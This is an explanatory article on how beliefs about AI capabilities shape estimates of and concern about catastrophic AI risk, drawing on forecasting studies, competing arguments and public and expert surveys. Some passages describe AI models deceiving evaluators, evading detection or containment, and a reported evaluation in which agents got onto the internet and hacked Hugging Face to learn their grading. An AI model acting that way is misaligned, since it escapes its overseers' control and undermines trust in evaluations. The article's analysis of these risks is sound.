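# How beliefs about AI capabilities shape concern about catastrophic AI risk

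## What capability beliefs, risk estimates and concern are

Debate about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) involves beliefs about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date, and about how likely those systems are to cause harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of society. It seems natural to expect that the more capable someone thinks AI is, the more dangerous they will think it is.

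People who expect similar AI capabilities can give very different estimates of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of structured argument in 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%, respectively.

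### Terms and thresholds

A *capability belief* is what a person thinks AI systems can do now, or will be able to do by some date, in a given field or in general. A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Researchers ask either for the year by which AI has a given chance, often 50%, of reaching that level, or for the chance that it will do so by a given year. The Centre for the Governance of AI asked the second kind of question when it polled 2,000 Americans for a January 2019 report. In the report's chapter *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2028, and an 88% chance by 2068.

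Studies use different levels of capability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, used AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker that ran an essay contest on AI risk, used AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost. Two people who name the same year may therefore be referring to different capabilities. People may also agree about one level of capability and disagree about the next. The sceptics and the worried participants did so in 2023, when they differed over how long AI would take to go far beyond humans in every relevant domain.

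*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of society, but studies set different thresholds for it. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament set theirs at the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts using a much lower threshold of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that these experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. An event that killed two million people would count as catastrophic in Noetel's study but fall far short in the tournament, so the two groups' percentages are not directly comparable.

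*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which credits the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, conceded that the phrase is jargon and that "extinction risk" is sometimes better because everyone understands it. The two terms don't mean quite the same thing, though. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a case in which Earth becomes uninhabitable but people, or successors relevantly like them, live about as well on other planets. In that case, the end of human life on Earth would not be an existential catastrophe.

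Conversely, humanity can survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute counted an unrecoverable collapse, which it defined as at least a million years with either a population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. That definition excludes a world where several billion people live comfortably but have lost all say over their future. A person's probability that AI ends in existential catastrophe is informally called "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) generally includes permanent disempowerment in doom, so such a world would count under its usage. No standard method exists for calculating p(doom).

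### Probability, worry and priority

A survey about AI danger can ask people for its probability, their level of worry, or the priority it deserves among other problems. *Concern* here means worry or priority, neither of which is an estimate of probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) says that analysts, policymakers and the public want to know how worried they should be, but often ask how likely a catastrophe is instead.

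People can give a low risk estimate and still be very concerned, or give a high one and be less concerned. Two sceptics in the 2023 exercise gave probabilities that were low by the standards of the debate but were still quite concerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The other saw no reason for policy to differ depending on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

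The priority given to a risk depends on its probability, the stakes and the cost of a remedy. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked what a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to avoid extinction by AI, and found that even a low probability justified substantial spending on safety research. People can also endorse a priority without having a specific probability in mind. In May 2023, many scientists signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not have to agree on how large that risk was to sign it.

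Agreement scales bring a problem of their own. Of Field's experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both items, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. There is no contradiction in that: a person may think a danger real and worth a researcher's attention, and also think that its loudest advocates exaggerate. But neither percentage reveals what probability these experts would give. (Only about 10% of the people Field wrote to replied, so the shares are a rough guide to the profession in any case.)

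Similar figures can measure different things. In GovAI's poll, 12% of Americans expected the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence to be "extremely bad", possibly including human extinction. In an earlier survey, AI researchers gave that kind of outcome an average probability of 9%. Each poll respondent picked a single outcome, so the 12% is a share of people, whereas the 9% is an average of probabilities. That average could result from every researcher answering 9%, or from a few answering 90% and the rest close to 0%.

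### How a capability belief enters a risk estimate

Let K stand for AI reaching some stated capability by a given date, and C for a catastrophe. A person's probability of catastrophe then has two parts:

P(C) = P(K) · P(C|K) + P(not K) · P(C|not K)

P(K) is the capability belief, expressed as a probability. P(C|K) is the *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe if AI reaches the capability, and P(C|not K) is the probability of catastrophe if it does not. The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent.

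Two invented people, Ana and Ben, both give K a probability of 0.3 and put the chance of catastrophe without K at 0.001. Ana's conditional risk is 0.01 and Ben's is 0.3. Ana's total risk is therefore 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.001, or 0.37%, and Ben's is 9.1%. After seeing an impressive new system, both raise their probability of K to 0.6. Ana's total rises to 0.64% and Ben's to 18.0%. The same change in belief about capability has raised Ben's estimate by about nine percentage points and Ana's by about a quarter of one.

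The change in P(C) equals the change in P(K) multiplied by the gap between P(C|K) and P(C|not K). The gap is 0.009 for Ana and 0.299 for Ben. If the gap is zero, even a good demonstration should not change P(C). A person who thinks that advanced AI would mostly protect humanity from other disasters has a negative gap, so evidence of greater capability should make that person less afraid. Ana's estimate has risen by a factor of 1.7 and Ben's by a factor of 2, so a researcher who compares ratios will find them about equally responsive, while one who compares percentage points will report that Ana barely reacted.

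The example holds conditional risk fixed, but real news can change it. Six of the worried participants in the 2023 exercise lowered their forecasts of catastrophe while it ran. Three of the six attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable language model than earlier ones.

Some funders have asked separately about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, will arrive and how dangerous it would be. Open Philanthropy's contest had one question on the probability of AGI by 2043 and another on the probability of existential catastrophe through loss of control, given AGI by 2070. Its judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the timeline and from about 5% to about 50% on the conditional risk, so in ratio terms they disagreed more about the risk than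 about the timeline. For a similar contest, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed, had put the conditional risk at 15% and the probability of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Because its timeline figures are for different dates than its conditional one, they show only that its probability of AGI by 2070 is between 20% and 60%, which puts the implied risk from AGI developed by 2070 between 3% and 9%.

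Growiec and Prettner break the conditional risk down further. In their scheme transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, first has to arrive (probability p₁) and then take over the main decisions in society (p₂). Disaster follows if its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), or if its goals are good at the outset but it resists correction when they later prove mistaken (p₄). That gives

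p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

with no risk from AI at all if transformative AI never arrives. The scheme leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, as they acknowledge, and those are the dangers most likely to come from weaker systems. Its value is in showing how different opinions can add up to the same total. Put all four probabilities at 0.5 and p(doom) is 19%. Put arrival at 1, takeover and misalignment at 0.3 and resistance to correction at 0.5, and it is 20%. Proof that transformative AI was on its way would double the 19% to about 38%. It would do nothing to the 20%, whose holder was already certain. These are Growiec and Prettner's own illustrations; they knew of no study that had asked experts for the four components.

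### Updating on evidence

An *update* is a change in a person's probability for a claim after new evidence. Bayes' rule determines how large the update should be. The rule is simplest when stated in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

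Ana and Ben started with K at 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose the new system's test score had a 70% chance of occurring if K was coming and a 20% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so the odds become 3 to 2 and the probability becomes 0.6. The same score would raise the estimate of someone who began at 0.9 only to 0.97, and would not change the estimate of anyone who thought the score equally likely either way. A person who hears of a new AI ability and keeps the same estimate may therefore not have ignored the news. Without a question about what people expected, a before-and-after poll cannot distinguish those who refused to update from those who had already expected the ability.

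The rule also applies when nothing happens. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic who starts with a 1% estimate of the chance of catastrophe and considers a *crux*, a question whose answer would change that estimate. The sceptic thinks a "yes" is 20% likely. A "yes" would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must be the original 1%. Anyone who would become more afraid if a dangerous ability appeared should therefore become a little less afraid each year that it could have appeared but did not.

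Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason this way must agree if they start from identical prior probabilities and each one's current estimate and rationality are common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and adds that the assumption of identical priors is problematic in practice. Ana and Ben began with different conditional risks, so their priors were not identical, and the test score was evidence only about K.

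### The evidence behind a single probability

Lohn objects that p(doom) combines randomness and ignorance in a single figure. He imagines a six-sided die of which a person has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the chance could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star.

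For AI, he proposes three numbers that sum to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. The implied probability is C/(C + N). An expert with 0.25, 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%. So does an expert with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, whose estimate rests on hardly any evidence. The two would give the same answer in a poll, but they should respond very differently to new evidence. The first has no ignorance to shift, but if the second shifted 0.01 from ignorance to catastrophe, the implied probability would rise from 25% to 79%.

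By the same arithmetic, Lohn shows that a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could have the same amount of evidence for catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they think they have against it. Whether real experts differ in this way is unknown, because the studies he discusses did not measure this. He also acknowledges that his three numbers are as subjective as a probability, that analysts have had less practice with them, and that different rules for combining experts' answers give different results. Even with these limitations, a stable average can hide a change in how sure people are. Open Philanthropy allowed for this in its contest, where an essay could win by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution without changing the central estimate.

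### Kinds of evidence and what each can show

Theoretical arguments are about the conditional risk itself. They can establish which further assumptions lead from capability to catastrophe, but not how many people accept those assumptions. Polls of the public and surveys of AI researchers show how common beliefs about capability and risk are, and whether people who hold one tend to hold the other. They are weak evidence about cause, since a person who already fears AI may pay more attention to what it can do. The experts who reply may also differ from those who do not.

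Forecasting tournaments collect explicit probabilities and the reasons for them. Some also include conditional questions, which come closest to measuring P(C|K) directly; the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with such questions between May 2022 and October 2023. Forecasts for 2030 can be scored soon, but forecasts for 2100 will stay unscored for the rest of most participants' lives, and a good record on short-run questions may or may not carry over to them. When forecasters estimate a risk conditional on a test result and that result later occurs, researchers can compare how much the forecasters expected to change their estimates with how much they actually do. So far, this has been possible only for a narrow set of dangers, such as engineered disease.

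Experiments offer the best evidence of cause because researchers randomly assign which fact, AI answer or message each person sees. Some test how people infer an AI's ability from what they see it do, and others test how much wording alone changes a stated probability or level of worry. Most last minutes, and an effect measured right after reading may be gone in a month. New AI systems and serious incidents may influence the whole public, but it is hard to tell what caused any change in beliefs or concern because there is no comparison group, and capabilities, press coverage and government responses all change within the same few weeks.

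## Arguments over whether more capable AI is more dangerous

An argument that AI will destroy humanity needs a premise about how capable AI will be. As in Growiec and Prettner's scheme, it also needs the premises that the AI's goals conflict with ours, that people fail to correct it, and that it has power over the world. If the danger is misuse, a person's harmful aim replaces the AI's conflicting goals, and the system may not need to be very capable in general.

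More capability can also make the other premises more likely to be true, because a more capable system may be better at hiding its faults and gaining power. Writers disagree about how strong these effects are.

### High capability and high risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares link AI capability to catastrophe more closely than almost anyone else in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

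The blogger Scott Alexander argues in his *Book Review* that developers do not know how to give an AI specific goals. So far they have added superficial tendencies to comply and trusted that the systems are too dumb for mistakes to matter much. In his view, growing ability removes that protection, and AI that becomes smarter than people may replace them, as people replaced less intelligent animals.

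Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise about power with an analogy to chess. They expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity as easily as today's chess programs defeat the best human players.

A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, replied that the thesis depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard it is to align an AI (to make its goals match what its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reader could therefore accept all of the book's forecasts about capability and still give a much lower conditional risk. The third question matters because weaker systems may fail first in ways that people survive and learn from.

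Other critics object to the form of the argument. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists it among the replies to the book. An untestable claim can still be true, but if nothing AI does before the catastrophe could count against the claim, its supporters should not cite each new ability as evidence for it.

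### High capability and limited power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They argue that safety depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because of their tools and knowledge.

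Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which people could lose control of AI: a capable system gains power, and that power lets it act against people. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step by restricting what AI systems can access and do. They suggest audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires.

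Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the chess analogy. Chess rewards very fast calculation, and they think few important real-world tasks do. They therefore doubt that AI will be much more capable than people using AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, responds that the history of chess may show how their argument will age. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess, a human partner can now hardly do better than defer to the machine.

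Their other main argument is that society adopts new technology slowly. The productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption gives organisations time to test a system in minor jobs before they trust it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

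This argument is much weaker against a system that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call it an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect deception as well as commit it. People who fear superintelligence expect the deceptive system to evade detection. Both sides can accept the same evidence about current models, because they disagree about whether improvements will help deception or detection more.

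Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" and do not give a probability of catastrophe. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements showed whether it would. A speculative risk is not necessarily small, and they recommend research to reduce the uncertainty.

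When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, interest in their essay rose. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* told these new readers that they might have misunderstood it. The essay's thesis does not depend on AI progress stalling, so people should not become more sympathetic to it after a weak model or less sympathetic after a breakthrough.

Misuse is harder to fit into this view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the essay's account of the labour market but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that they had never relied on slow adoption to protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.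 Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, and on how much governments spend on defences. News of a new ability should therefore change their estimate of the risk from misuse if the ability helps attackers more than defenders. They expect disruption, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk.

### Low capability as a reason for low risk

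Other writers reject the first premise. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI. He thinks nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. If he is right, the argument from superintelligence fails for now, even if its claims about goals and control are correct. His conclusion covers only dangers that require superintelligence, and he acknowledges in his title that pursuing it can still cause harm.

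Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a different argument about risk, though he is often put in the same camp because he doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. From a 2024 episode, it extracted 15 premises behind LeCun's conclusion that people overstate catastrophic risks. Only two are claims that AI cannot help with something dangerous. He said that language models gave no meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons beyond what search engines and libraries offer, and that they could not supply the practical expertise needed to build them.

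Most of the other premises are about control. LeCun expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that engineers could add safeguards at each stage, as they had made jet engines safer over decades. He thought that AI would have no drive to dominate unless people built one in, and that good AI systems could be used against rogue ones. He also expected everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tried to manipulate them, a premise that relies on AI being very capable. Evidence that AI is powerful should therefore not reduce LeCun's confidence, though evidence that it is improving too suddenly for safeguards to keep up should.

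An AI system's inability to do something is reassuring only if the harm requires that ability and the inability lasts. LeCun's claim about weapons was about the language models of 2024, and it has to be reassessed for each new model. Weak AI can also cause harm because of what it cannot do, though this kind of harm falls far short of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

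### Low capability and other harms

Such failures matter most to writers who think that the industry exaggerates what AI can do and that AI is harmful anyway. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has for years combined doubts about language models with calls for regulation. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack the industry's claims in *The AI Con* (2025). Koçak and colleagues cite the book for the view that attention to existential risk distracts from more immediate problems such as lost jobs and misinformation. A person who holds this view may tell a pollster they are very concerned about AI while giving low estimates of both its capability and the risk of catastrophe.

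These critics often add that warning of catastrophe advertises the product, since saying that an AI system could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. O'Sullivan (2025) makes a similar charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describing technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

Some warnings from inside the industry do sound like advertising. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in 2026 that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. He also said that AI could become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. But after his post, Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.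 A company gains little from an advertisement that leads legislators to demand a ban on its product, unless it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more. The charge of advertising also fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, since they are selling a book and have no AI system to promote.

A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give someone's word less weight. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its models were dangerous, the warning is not evidence either way. But the company's motive is no reason to dismiss an independent test of the same models, and it does not show that the danger is small.

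### Abilities that matter for particular dangers

Inferring danger from an impressive ability also has problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, warned that exceptional performance on some tasks can mislead people into expecting general, humanlike intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which is a strength of language models, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could do a lawyer's job. Evidence of general ability is also only indirect evidence of a specific danger, which may require skills that the test did not cover.

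Yudkowsky was more specific about the abilities he fears on the same podcast, saying that the critical moment comes when an AI can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get past security measures. An AI could do any of these things without being better than people at everything.

In cybersecurity, tools can outperform any human at a task without causing a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale that people cannot match, and that anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so they benefited more than attackers. Even so, during the transition there was a period when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. Newer AI may again help attackers first, and the record of earlier tools does not show how long that would last.

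A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so an AI that answers difficult biology questions removes only some of the obstacles. How much danger it adds depends on whether information was what the attacker lacked. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attack even if the AI's advice were perfect.

Narayanan and Kapoor made falsifiable predictions in two areas. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* lists both predictions as already falsified or soon to be. The persuasion prediction is hard to settle because of the words "against their own interests". Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed an earlier test in which AI persuaded people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because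 people often donate willingly. By that standard, AI could become much better than people at changing minds and raising money without refuting the prediction.

Autonomous action is the hardest of these abilities to reconcile with the argument from slow adoption. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to learn how they were being graded. No customer had adopted those agents for important work, so slow adoption could not have stopped them.

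### What divides guests on one podcast

The positions above come from a few prominent writers. Koçak and colleagues looked for the same divisions in almost every episode of the podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and separately broke the arguments down into conclusions and premises. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as definitional, factual, causal, evaluative (about what is good or bad) or a forecast.

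The models identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared optimists' arguments with pessimists', leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and classified the conclusions as incompatible in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. They then identified the premises on which each pair clashed. Some clashes would disappear if the speakers settled another one, so Koçak and colleagues focused on those that would not, which they call roots. The table compares the kinds of premise that speakers used with the kinds on which they clashed.

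| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers clashed over causes and forecasts more often than would be expected by chance, and over facts and values less often. Koçak and colleagues describe the division as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process whose abilities and failures people cannot foresee.

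One of the optimists' main arguments, made by ten speakers, was that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. But many disagreements had sources other than doubt about capability. When the models compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, they found three root disagreements: whether AI would improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance. Only the first is about how capability will develop, but four further disagreements depended on it.

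The results depend partly on how the researchers defined their categories. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* had no separate category for forecasts and traced the split over existential risk to causal premises. In the later version, forecasts are the second-largest source of disagreement. The "factual" label describes only how a speaker presents a claim. LeCun's statement about biological weapons counts as factual whether or not it is true, so the low share of factual clashes does not mean the speakers had their facts right. The forecast category includes predictions about society as well as about AI, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from beliefs about AI capabilities.

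Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments for 30 of the summaries. In the final round, both fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments. But they compared the arguments with summaries written by the models, and they had seen the same 30 summaries in an earlier round, before the researchers improved the system. For the later steps, in which the models identified which arguments clashed and why, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed. This is weaker evidence than a human check because the models can make the same mistake.

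The sample is also narrow. One host chose the guests, and his interviews favour scientific and technical argument, which may leave less room for conflicts over values. The models did detect such conflicts in the debate about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. Koçak and colleagues also note that what people say in public may differ from the reasoning behind their views. A guest who distrusts AI companies, for example, may give a technical reason for it on a technical podcast.

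## What the public expects of AI in each field, and how much it worries

People who answer a public survey have a few minutes and a fixed set of answers, so researchers learn much less about their reasoning than about that of Fridman's guests, who had hours to explain themselves. But surveys reach ordinary people, and some include questions about both what AI will do and how people feel about it.

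Public views of AI depend heavily on the field. In mid-March 2026, Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 American adults by phone. According to The Straits Times' *More than half of the US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities and 7% thought it would increase them. Nearly two-thirds expected it to make education worse, while 27% expected an improvement. A slight majority opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, and 36% were in favour.

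Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put similar questions to about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Most officials (62%) thought AI would be good for American innovation between 2025 and 2050, but 83% expected more surveillance. 55% expected AI to make physical health worse, while 25% expected it to make it better. The surveys below show that people expect a great deal of AI in health, but expecting AI to be capable in a field is different from expecting the field to go well. For example, AI could discover new drugs and still leave people less healthy if they spend more time sitting at screens.

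### Hopeful, ambivalent and sceptical Swedes

For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 (25.4%) did so. Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who said it would then chose the period in which they expected it.

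| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57.3% |
| Mass unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| Much better living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% |
| Computers or robots that do all jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% |

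Fors Connolly and colleagues treat the last item as their measure of AGI. Oddly, more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. Some respondents may have thought a machine could outwit humanity without being able to do jobs like cutting hair, and others may not have compared the two questions.

The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents with similar patterns of answers. They found three groups, which they called optimists (46.7% of respondents), ambivalents (42.2%) and sceptics (11.2%). Among the optimists, 96% expected medical breakthroughs and 60% expected better living standards, while only 21% expected mass unemployment. Among the ambivalents, 81% expected medical breakthroughs, but about 70% expected mass unemployment and a similar share expected democracy to deteriorate. Only a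 third of the sceptics expected medical breakthroughs and none expected better living standards, yet just 8% expected mass unemployment.

Optimism about AI in Sweden therefore does not come from expecting little of it. The sceptics expect the least, and most of them foresee neither the benefits nor the harms. The two larger groups both expect AI to transform medicine but disagree about what else it will do.

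One of the widest disagreements between ambivalents and optimists was about superintelligent machines *beyond human control*, which 65% of ambivalents and 11% of optimists expected. This gap doesn't show that belief in extreme capability separates the two groups, because someone who expected superintelligence but trusted people to control it had to answer no, just like someone who thought it impossible. The question about machines that do all jobs would have tested beliefs about capability more cleanly, but Fors Connolly and colleagues left it out of the class analysis because it was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. They also didn't ask about worry, so the groups describe what people expect and not how they feel.

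People who expected one development early tended to expect the others early too, whether the developments were good or bad. Among those who gave dates for both, the correlation between the dates for better living standards and for uncontrollable superintelligence was 0.53, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Many people seem to have a general sense of how fast AI is moving and apply it to both their hopes and their fears.

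### Experts and the German public on 71 statements

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, measured expectations and perceived risk separately, and for many more developments. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be (its "value"). The researchers also asked about risk to society, but dropped those answers because they closely matched the answers about personal risk.

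The participants were 1,100 German adults from a commercial panel and 119 academic AI experts, most of them working in Germany. The table gives average ratings for some of the statements, converted to a scale from −100 to +100 and rounded. Each cell lists the experts' average first, then the public's.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 79 / 47 | 5 / 21 | 54 / 32 | 61 / 16 |
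| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 55 / 6 | 39 / −15 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 | 3 / −34 |
| creates many jobs | 16 / −31 | −21 / 29 | 60 / 2 | 44 / −5 |
| determines warfare | 40 / 24 | 72 / 66 | 1 / −23 | −45 / −51 |
| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | 9 / −22 | −63 / −47 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 / 26 | 18 / 40 | −40 / −30 | −48 / −44 |
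| is more intelligent than humans | −6 / 18 | 16 / 49 | 12 / 5 | −4 / −22 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |

In medicine, the public was fairly comfortable with AI diagnosing patients but not with AI deciding how to treat them, which people considered less likely and much riskier. An AI that can diagnose an illness has much of the knowledge it needs to recommend a treatment, so the difference in perceived risk probably has more to do with who makes the decision than with how capable the system is.

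The public and the experts both thought that AI would probably destroy many jobs, and they gave this almost the same risk rating. The experts thought it slightly likely that AI would also create many jobs, while the public thought this unlikely. The two groups nearly agreed about war. In personal life, the public, unlike the experts, expected AI to make people lonely, though both groups disliked the prospect about equally.

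On average across all 71 statements, the experts thought the developments more likely than the public did (25 against 13) and less risky (19 against 35). This suggests that expecting more of AI does not always make people more afraid of it.

Members of the public expected less of AI than the experts did in most everyday roles, but they thought it more likely that AI would become more intelligent than humans, escape human control or destroy humanity. They also saw more risk in each of these outcomes.

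The public's rating of −20 for "destroys humanity" corresponds to an average answer of about 3 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with about 1.6 for the experts. It does not mean that the public thinks extinction is likely or has a particular probability in mind. People who have no idea may tick a box near the middle, which would raise the public's average for any outcome that experts consider very unlikely. Consistent with this, Brauner and colleagues found that the public's average likelihood ratings varied less from statement to statement than the experts' did.

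The expert averages are also imprecise. Each of the 119 experts rated only 15 statements, so each statement was rated by only about 25 experts. Brauner and colleagues found the experts through their own networks, publication lists and referrals, and 11 of the 119 claimed no more than basic knowledge of AI.

### Expected likelihood and perceived risk

Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and checked whether people who thought the developments more likely also thought them riskier. Among the public, the correlation was positive but weak (0.21), so differences in expected likelihood account for less than 5% of the variation in perceived risk. Among the experts it was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size. Brauner and colleagues conclude that the experts' expectations are independent of the risks they see, but their data don't establish this, because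 the margin of error for the experts easily includes the public's figure.

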